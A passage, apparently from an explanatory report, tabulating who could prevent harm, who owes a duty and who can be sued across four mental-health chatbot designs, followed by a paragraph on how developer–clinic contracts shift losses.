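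| Design | Who could have prevented the harm | Who owed a professional duty | Whom the user could sue | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved content | The developer, through its matching rule and crisis classifier; the content's reviewers, if the text itself was unsafe | Usually nobody, unless a clinician recommended the app to a patient | The developer; a deployer that chose or configured the app carelessly; a model maker only if its model sorted the messages | Whether stored text counts as information or as part of a product |
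| Review before sending | The counsellor; the deployer, through workload and hours; the developer and model maker, through the quality of the draft | The counsellor, if licensed and treating the user | The counsellor and their employer; the developer; possibly the model maker | How carefully a reviewer must check a draft, and whether approval protects the developer in the United States |
| Supervised service | The developer, through detection; the deployer, through staffing; the clinician, through selecting patients and answering alerts | The prescribing or supervising clinician | The clinician and deployer; the developer; possibly the model maker | How much a competent supervisor must read, and who answers for a danger the software missed |
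| Fully automatic chatbot | The developer; the model maker, through training and testing; a deployer, if there is one, by not offering it | Usually nobody | The developer; the model maker if its model was defective or it helped to integrate it; a deployer that offered the chatbot carelessly | In the United States, whether the chatbot is a product and whether its developer must alert anyone to a danger |

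A contract between a developer and a clinic can change who finally pays. The developer might promise to cover the clinic's losses from faulty software, or require the clinic to cover the developer's losses. The user didn't sign the contract and can generally still sue either company. A small clinic that has agreed to cover a large developer's losses could lose far more from one missed message than it earned from the chatbot.
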